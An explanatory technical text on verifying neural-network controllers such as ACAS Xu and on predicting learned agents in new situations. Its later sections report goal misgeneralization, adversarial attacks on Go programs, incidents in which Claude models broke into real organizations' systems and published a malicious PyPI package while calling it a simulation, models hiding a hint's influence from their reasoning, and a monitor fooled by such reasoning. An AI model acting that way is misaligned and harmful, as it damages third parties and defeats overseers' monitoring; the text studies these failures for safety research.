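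The designers described encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process and computed the expected cost of each advisory in advance, for every state on a grid. The system then looks up these costs and picks the advisory with the lowest one. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) report in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* that the original tables would have taken up hundreds of gigabytes. A coarser grid reduced this to 2 gigabytes, which may still be too much for certified aircraft computers. A second round of compression replaced the tables with 45 neural networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude.

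Each network has five inputs, six inner layers of 50 ReLU units and five outputs, for 13,305 weights per network and about 599,000 in total. At 4 bytes each, the weights take up 2.4 megabytes, roughly 800 times less than the 2-gigabyte tables. Published figures for the reduction range from a factor of 1,000 down to about 400. The lower figure is based on the 5 megabytes that Sheikhi and Bak report, which is about what the weights would take up at 8 bytes each.

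*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reported that the compressed system performed as well as the table in simulation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks directly with ACAS Xu tables and found larger differences. The networks agreed with the table 92% to 99% of the time in states where its advisory was "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the time where it called for a turn.

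These figures may exaggerate the problem. The tables used ten values for the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude, but the networks used nine, so the networks may have been trained on a different version of the tables. The comparison also counts a weak left turn in place of a strong one as an error, although the difference may be harmless. Still, high overall accuracy is weak evidence that a collision-avoidance system is safe if most states require no action.

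### Proving properties of a network's outputs

A *verifier* is a program that takes a network, a range for each input and a condition on the outputs. It tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in those ranges or to find a counterexample. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed Reluplex, an influential early verifier, and tested it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

The main difficulty is that each ReLU unit has two modes: it is either *active* and passes its input on, or it outputs 0. Once the mode of every unit is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check the condition. Take the small controller from an earlier section, which responds to a displacement *x* with the force 1 − ReLU(*x* + 1) + ReLU(*x* − 1). Suppose its designers want to prove that the force is never positive when *x* is between 0 and 3. Two units have four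 combinations of modes, but the first unit is always active in this range, so only two cases remain:

- If *x* is at most 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the force is 1 − (*x* + 1) = −*x*, which is never positive.
- If *x* is above 1, the force is 1 − (*x* + 1) + (*x* − 1) = −1.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 such units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It builds on the *simplex method*, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate numbers that can temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repeatedly corrects a number that is out of range or a pair that breaks the rule. It splits a unit into its two cases only occasionally and can ignore many units altogether.

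Katz and colleagues used this method to prove, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never do if it is close and on a collision course. Earlier verifiers had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single inner layer of 10 to 20 units.

No verifier can be fast on every network unless P = NP, because finding a counterexample is NP-complete. This can be shown by turning a 3SAT formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "x or not-y or z", one unit computes ReLU(1 − x − (1 − y) − z), which is 1 if all three literals are false and 0 if at least one is true. Adding the outputs of these units for all clauses gives the number of false clauses.

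The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. To detect this, the network computes 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) for each variable, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input makes both sums 0, so a verifier that can quickly decide whether such an input exists can also quickly solve 3SAT. The problem is also in NP because, given the right mode for each unit, a linear check confirms that a counterexample exists.

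The theorems about policy size don't imply this result, which also holds for small networks. A network with *c* + 2*v* units is enough to encode a formula with *c* clauses and *v* variables, so a policy can be small and fast and still be very hard to verify.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers have become much better since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them on standard hardware. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes upper and lower limits for each unit's value and splits the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. The table shows its results on some of the main-track benchmarks.

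| Benchmark | Weights per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| 3SAT formulas turned into networks | 100 to 35,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet (classifying images) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
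| VGGNet16 (classifying images) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole main track | About 100 to 138 million | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

Three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. In the original experiments, some of these problems took days and others never finished.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In the VGGNet16 problems, the verifier must determine whether slight changes to the pixels of one image can change the network's classification. With such narrow input ranges, most units can stay in one mode, so there are few cases to check. The ACAS Xu properties cover large regions of the input space, which makes verification harder for a network of the same size. The 3SAT results don't contradict the theorem either, since the formulas had at most 100 variables.

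Verifiers can make mistakes, so a reported proof may be false. In the main track, the winner gave one wrong answer, the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and an early prototype gave 955, including cases where it reported a counterexample but didn't supply one. Some false proofs may also have gone unnoticed. One tool, which gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, reported proofs for all 200 problems on vision transformers. That benchmark can expose few false proofs because its designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples. The organizers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

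The second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems and gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. AI is therefore making verifiers easier to build, although verification is still as hard in the worst case.

The network analyzed in a proof can also differ from the one running on the aircraft. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that verification may treat weights as exact real numbers, while the running program rounds its results. Rounding can change which advisory the network gives when an input is very close to the boundary between two advisories.

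The violations of the 47 ACAS Xu properties could be frequent or rare in practice. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, calculate guaranteed limits on their probability. Their method divides the input space into boxes and uses a verifier to try to prove that the network is always safe or always unsafe within each box. If the safe boxes have a total probability of 97% and the unsafe ones 1%, the probability of a safe output is between 97% and 99%. The method then subdivides the most probable undecided boxes to narrow this interval. The result depends on the assumed distribution of inputs, which in this paper is a bell curve around a given input.

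### Correct advisories and safe flights

Most of this work concerns a single output of the network. For example, one ACAS Xu property requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network that alternated every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn would satisfy this property, but the aircraft would keep flying almost straight toward the intruder.

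To rule this out, one needs *closed-loop verification*, which proves a property of the controller and the physical system it steers, over time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof for the 45 networks. They made favorable assumptions: perfect sensors, aircraft that follow each advisory immediately and exactly, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight. A collision here means that the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude. Bak and Tran's method works as follows:

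1. Divide the possible states into cells. At first, each cell covers 500 feet in each horizontal direction, 100 feet per second of speed for each aircraft, and 1.5 degrees of heading. Before each run of a network, round the state to a fixed value for its cell.
2. Divide all collision states into groups in the same way. Covering them takes 4 groups for position, 11 and 12 for the two speeds, 240 for heading, 5 for the previous advisory and 2 for whether the aircraft are changing altitude relative to each other. Multiplied together, these make 1,267,200 groups.
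3. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
4. Run the networks on the rounded states in that earlier region, and keep only the states in which they would actually have given that advisory.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no states are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active. If the second happens, the rounded system allows a collision.
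6. Replay the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is real. If not, make the cells smaller and try again.

Working backward saves a great deal of computation, because the search can discard most routes into a collision as soon as they require an advisory the networks would not have given. If the search finds no route for any group, the rounded system is safe. The original system might still be unsafe, since its advisories can vary within a cell.

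The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft began turning as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but couldn't get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

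In a third case, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range, so the network received a very different number for nearly the same situation.

Bak and Tran then narrowed the conditions and proved that the rounded system was safe when the aircraft carrying it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision that also occurred without rounding.

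### Why simulation missed most of the danger

Researchers had originally evaluated the system with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran repeated a test of this size 100 times for each of two conditions, choosing starting states at random and using the same favorable assumptions as in their proof. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each test produced about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million runs, so a single test of 1.5 million runs would most likely have found none.

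A designer who relied on the simulations might also have wrongly concluded that the system was safe at moderate speeds. Nearly all the collisions in the simulations involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When the two stayed at the same altitude, the highest speed at which the aircraft collided in 150 million runs was 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882. When their relative altitude was changing, the figures were 343 and 964.

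In other respects, the proof is less realistic than simulations, which can include noisy sensors, slow reactions and intruders that turn. Bak and Tran left out all three. Sheikhi and Bak later simulated random encounters at the same altitude in which the intruder kept turning, and found 50 to 75 times as many collisions as with an intruder that flew straight. They thought the tools of the time could not fully prove closed-loop safety unless one changed the controller by rounding its inputs.

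For some controllers, however, a verifier can prove closed-loop safety by checking a single step. The designers look for a set of states and prove that every state in it satisfies the safety requirement, and that one step of the controller and the physical system from any of these states always leads to a state in the set. Since the same argument applies at every step, a system that starts in the set stays safe forever.

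The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind for systems with two to six state variables. In each one, a single network contained the controller, a model of the physical system and a learned description of the safe set. Three verifiers solved all 12, finding proofs for six and counterexamples for the other six. A counterexample doesn't necessarily mean the controller is dangerous, because the designers may have chosen the wrong set. Finding a suitable set is difficult in systems with many variables.

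### Turning the network back into a table

Rounding in effect turns the network back into a table policy, as Bak and Tran note. The network still computes the entries, but there are only finitely many, so it can be verified by running it on the rounded states that could precede a collision. The method therefore works for a network of any size or design. With the first set of cells, each of the 45 networks can receive about 1.5 billion different rounded states, but the backward search visits only the ones it needs to check.

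As with tables, the number of input combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Five inputs with 100 possible values each give 10¹⁰ combinations, and ten give 10²⁰. Rounding is therefore practical for a controller that receives a few measurements, but not for one that receives camera images.

A *Safety Net* keeps both the network and part of the table. The designers run the network on every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In use, the system rounds the state to the nearest grid point, checks whether that point is in the store, and runs the network only if it isn't. The combined system matches the full table at every grid point regardless of the network's accuracy, though a less accurate network needs a larger store.

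Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such systems for two simplified relatives of ACAS Xu. One advises turns, with 40 networks and about 2.2 million grid points in total. The other advises climbs and descents, with 9 networks and about 36 million grid points.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
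| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Plain table with 1 byte per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 gigabytes that a table for the real system would need, but the real system has far more states. As the last row shows, a plain list of advisories for the simplified systems would be smaller than either Safety Net. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink the second system's Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would reduce the plain list to about 17 MiB. The study therefore shows how to get an exact match, but it does not yet show that the network saves space. The network could save space for the full system, which would have over a billion states in each part of the table.

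The guarantee covers only the grid points. Between them, the original system blends the costs of neighboring points, while a Safety Net applies the advisory of the nearest one. Matching the table also doesn't prove that the aircraft stay apart, because the table could contain a mistake or rely on a wrong model of how aircraft move.

Boniol and colleagues drop the network and compress the table without errors. They write each state as 30 bits and store the advisories in *binary decision diagrams*. Like the decision tree for a table policy, such a diagram tests one bit at a time, but it stores identical parts only once. In ACAS Xu, large neighboring regions have the same advisory, so many parts of the diagram are identical.

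The diagram's size depends on the order in which it tests the bits. The table used after a strong right turn has almost 90 million states. Its diagram had 902,180 nodes when it tested the bits in the table's own order. A better order reduced this to 483,638, or one node for about 186 states. At 12 bytes per node, the smaller diagram would take up about 6 megabytes.

These diagrams also make it easy to check properties of single outputs. To find out whether the table ever gives "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead, a program builds a second diagram for "intruder close ahead", combines it with the diagram for "clear of conflict", and checks whether any state satisfies both. Like every compact policy, this approach depends on the table being regular enough. It also requires computing the whole table first.

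### Learned policies in planning domains

A planning task describes the physical system as a list of actions with exact effects, but it can have far too many states to check one by one. Marcel Vinzent, Jörg Hoffmann and colleagues adapted a technique from software verification to try to prove that a small network's choice of actions can never lead from a given set of starting states to an unsafe state.

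Their method groups states by a few true-or-false statements, such as "the truck has less than 5 units of fuel". It draws an arrow from one group to another only if, in at least one state of the first group, the network chooses an action that leads to the second. Each arrow requires a query about the network's output, similar to the queries Reluplex answers. If no chain of arrows leads from the starting states to an unsafe group, the policy is safe.

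If such a chain exists, it may be a false alarm. One state in a group might be reachable from the start while a different state in the same group leads to danger, so the arrows form a chain that the agent could never follow. When this happens, the method adds a statement that separates the two states and tries again. This is similar to making Bak and Tran's cells smaller, but the groups can be large where details don't matter. In the worst case, the number of groups doubles with every added statement.

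### Blocking unsafe actions at run time

When a network is too hard to verify, its designers can add a *shield* and verify only that. A shield is a program that checks each action the network chooses, just before the agent carries it out, and replaces any action that could make the agent unsafe.

Suppose a robot moves at 2 meters per second, chooses an action every tenth of a second, and can brake at 2 meters per second squared. It needs 1 meter to stop and travels 0.2 meters between decisions. The shield therefore allows "forward" only if the path is clear for at least 1.2 meters, and brakes otherwise. After any forward step the shield allows, the robot still has the 1 meter it needs to stop, so it cannot hit a wall, whatever action the network chooses.

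The proof depends on its assumptions. If a person might walk toward the robot at 1.5 meters per second, the shield has to allow for another 1.65 meters, because the person keeps walking during the 0.1 seconds before the next decision and the second it takes to brake. The more a shield has to allow for, the more often it stops the robot from doing its job, and the proof doesn't measure this because even a robot that never moves would count as safe.

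A shield also needs a safe action to fall back on. Braking works for a ground robot, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. For the slow aircraft in Bak and Tran's first case, a shield with the same range might also have intervened too late. Intervening in time requires knowing from which states a collision can still be avoided.

The ground robot can answer that question with a single comparison. In general, a shield must either store a precomputed answer for every state or search at run time, so it faces the same tradeoff between storage and time as any other agent. Shields are most useful when safety depends on only a few features, even if doing the job well depends on many. They also need a model of what each action can lead to. For braking, a distance and a speed are enough, but nobody has a comparable model for every program or email a language-model agent could write. Such agents are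 also far too large for the proofs described here.

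## Can a learned agent's behavior be predicted in situations it was not trained on?

When designers can't prove what an agent will do, they have to predict it. They can look up a table policy's action in any state, and they can predict a planner's behavior by reasoning from its goal and world model. Someone playing against Stockfish can't foresee its moves, since that would take equal skill, but can be fairly sure it will win. Designers can predict a planner's mistakes in the same way. If the delivery robot's world model shows a door as open when it is locked, the robot will plan routes through that door.

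Designers can also run a trained network on any state they can describe and see what it does. But they can't run it on every state, and they usually can't read a goal or world model directly from its weights. So they predict its behavior mostly from how it behaved in training and testing, and they assume that new situations will resemble the old ones.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. It then passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

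(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when *p* is small. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. Even then, an agent that makes ten million decisions a day could still fail ten times a day.

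Some serious failures are about this rare. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, comprising six runs, in which a model broke into the systems of real organizations. That is about one run in 23,500. If the runs were independent, a test of 10,000 runs would have missed this behavior about 65% of the time. But four of the six were runs of the same exercise and attacked the same target. Repeating one exercise many times mostly shows how an agent behaves in that exercise, so a test needs many different situations as well as many runs.

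The 3/n limit also applies only to situations drawn the same way as the tests. For the ACAS Xu networks, a backward search found collisions at speeds where 150 million random simulations had produced none. The limit can fail completely if the agent's surroundings change after testing, or if an opponent chooses the situations.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

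"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines *goal misgeneralization* as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded. The paper describes this as potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes than an incompetent one.

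Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of the agent's behavior τ in the new surroundings. A mixture of agents that each pursue some reward gives the behavior probability p_agt(τ), and a mixture of arbitrary policies gives it probability p_dev(τ). The agent's goal has misgeneralized if it earns little of the intended reward and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). The definition refers only to behavior, so it doesn't require the agent to plan or to represent a goal internally.

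In every training level, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led the agent to the same place, so both rules earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever rule is easier, but it is hard to predict which that will be. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although the reward had not favored color over shape.

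An agent can also learn to overvalue a means to its goal. In a game that rewarded opening chests, the training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers gave the agent levels with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

More varied training can prevent such errors. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. An agent trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze needed more variety. It kept relying on the cheese's usual corner until the cheese could appear in a large region. In all these cases, the researchers knew which features to separate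 because they had linked them on purpose. Designers of a more complicated task may not know which features always occur together in their training data.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

An opponent can steer an agent into situations that its training didn't cover. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to do this to KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network in its search to predict KataGo's replies.

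An attacking program learned to beat the Go program KataGo using less than 14% of KataGo's training computation. It won more than 99% of its games when KataGo played without search, more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Yet the attacker plays Go badly, and amateurs can beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and letting the whole ring be captured. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

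The attack also contradicts the usual prediction that a planner will reach its goal somehow. KataGo searches, but it relies on its network to evaluate the positions it finds, and the network evaluates these rings incorrectly.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. The first used versions of KataGo whose developer had added hand-written ring positions to the training games. Such a version never lost to the original attacker, but after the attacker had trained against it, using 8% as much computation as the defense, the attacker won 92% of the time with a slight variation of the same trick. The second defense alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The table shows how new attackers did against these two defenses.

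| Defense | New attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones for no reason | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | A long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |

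The attack that made KataGo give away stones took 6% as much computation as training the defended network, and the long-ring attack took less than 5%.

For the third defense, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a transformer. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks, so the convolutional design can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

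After nine rounds of training against attackers, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against them, and deeper search made it harder for new attackers to win. But it seems to have learned to counter each version of the trick separately. To a person, the differences between the rings are minor, and the same simple defense works against all of them.

### Inconsistent answers to easy questions

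A language model's success on hard problems is not a reliable sign that it can solve easy ones, though people usually expect this of each other. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, with an original and three close variants in each group.

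The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small error rates explain part of the drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time gives four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time. The models could evidently solve the tasks, because they scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer the same question correctly next time.

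Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

### Agents that treated real systems as simulated

Anthropic's incidents happened in a situation the designers had not foreseen. The models had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic added a fourth incident and examined the first three in detail.

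In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened an account and published the package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described all of this as a simulation.

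In July, Anthropic had explained the incidents mainly as mistakes about what was real, but further experiments made this explanation less convincing. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model given the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to treat it as a sign that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless about the consequences and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, which Anthropic calls *biased reasoning*.

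The other two models went wrong in different ways. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and concluded it was on a full copy of it. It later recognized its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

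One possible cause resembles the problem in CoinRun. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumed it was in one would usually have been right. Anthropic suggests that this may have biased its models toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. But it found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during training.

The tests Anthropic ran before releasing its models did not reveal behavior this serious. None of them had combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These figures are hard to apply to real situations because the models took the harmful actions when they described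 their surroundings as fake in some way, which this time was correct.

### Do amortized systems pursue goals outside their training range?

Writers on AI safety disagree about what the distinction between direct and amortized optimization implies for situations an agent was not trained on. Those who expect amortized systems to be safer argue that a planner with more computing power can search further and find a course of action unlike anything it has done before, so its past behavior doesn't limit what it might do. A network trained on rewards can't extend its search in this way, because it only evaluates a learned function when it acts.

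On this view, such a network applies what worked before to a new situation rather than pursuing reward there, and its skill depends on how well the learned function generalizes. As situations become stranger, it should start making clumsy mistakes before it shows any cunning. Designers can also shape its behavior by choosing the training data. If the data contain little dangerous behavior, larger models should be safer because they represent the data more accurately.

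Critics reply that the training data determine an agent's behavior only in situations like those in the data. Elsewhere, the learned function can depart from the intended objective in ways nobody has checked. Researchers can predict how a larger model will do on data similar to its training data, but they can't list every way a new situation might differ. Choosing safe data may also be difficult. An agent that learns by exploring will produce more varied data when it has more computing power, and those data may include the same unwanted solutions a planner would find. Removing them could be as hard as restricting the planner's search.

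Critics also argue that a network may learn to plan internally if planning is the best way to fit its training data. Defenders of the safer view answer that a fixed number of layers leaves little room for search. This answer is partly convincing for a single forward pass, but the Sokoban networks that form and revise plans show that training can produce limited planning. Language models that write reasoning tokens can also run as many passes as a problem requires before they act.

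CoinRun partly supports both sides. As the safer view predicts, the agent did not pursue the reward in the new levels, but it was not clumsy either. Whether running to the right is called a goal or a habit matters little in these levels, because both predict the same behavior. But if something blocked the usual way, an agent with only a habit would probably get stuck, while one that planned would look for another route.

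Mythos 5 looked for another route when it couldn't get a phone number. The safer view therefore fits a game-playing network that chooses each action in one pass better than it fits a language-model agent that can plan in text. However, Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight. The incidents are evidence that an agent can pursue an assigned task by unforeseen means, but they don't show that it had acquired a different goal.

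### Does written reasoning make agents more predictable?

If a model's written reasoning reveals what its decisions depend on, people could use it much as they use a planner's goal and world model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help to predict its other answers. In one task, a model read a description of a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Another model then predicted what the first would answer for a patient who differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

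(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the score is 30%. The 18 models tested scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations were also more useful than those from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. Using the models' step-by-step reasoning instead of the explanations written for users led to the same conclusions.

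But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five models that made predictions. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to let a car drive on and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that people also predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions more accurately after reading its explanations. When language models made the predictions, step-by-step reasoning helped no more than a justification written after the answer. The stronger of two predictors gained 14.9 percentage points in accuracy with the reasoning and 15.6 with the justification. Both papers used questions close to the original,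 so their results provide little evidence about very unfamiliar situations.

Other researchers check whether the reasoning mentions something known to have influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, added misleading hints to exam questions and examined 10,506 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8% of these cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint. Someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases.

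Models are less likely to hide a hint's influence when the hint takes work to use. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, gave 11 models misleading hints that either stated an answer or required a calculation to find it. When the hints stated the answer, each model's rate of giving that answer without mentioning the hint was 3 to 38 percentage points higher than its rate of choosing it with no hint. GPT-5.5 had the largest difference. When the hints required calculation, the difference was never more than about 5 points.

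Part of the reason may be that a model has to write out any calculation it can't do without reasoning tokens. These calculations differ between models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply large numbers without writing out any steps, but most of the others could not. If models keep getting better at answering immediately, they will need to write out their steps for fewer tasks. However, models usually mentioned the hint even when they could have used it silently. Dhoot and Hao warn that models could stop being this open if developers trained them against programs that monitor their reasoning.

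Companies already use such monitors to detect misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested them in 24 environments. In almost all of these, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. The main exception was a task about telling users what they want to hear, where the reasoning revealed very little. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning so that it stays informative. But a monitor can read the reasoning only once the agent is in the situation. This may be early enough to stop an action, but designers can't use it to learn in advance which situations will cause trouble.

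A monitor can also perform worse when it reads an agent's reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.
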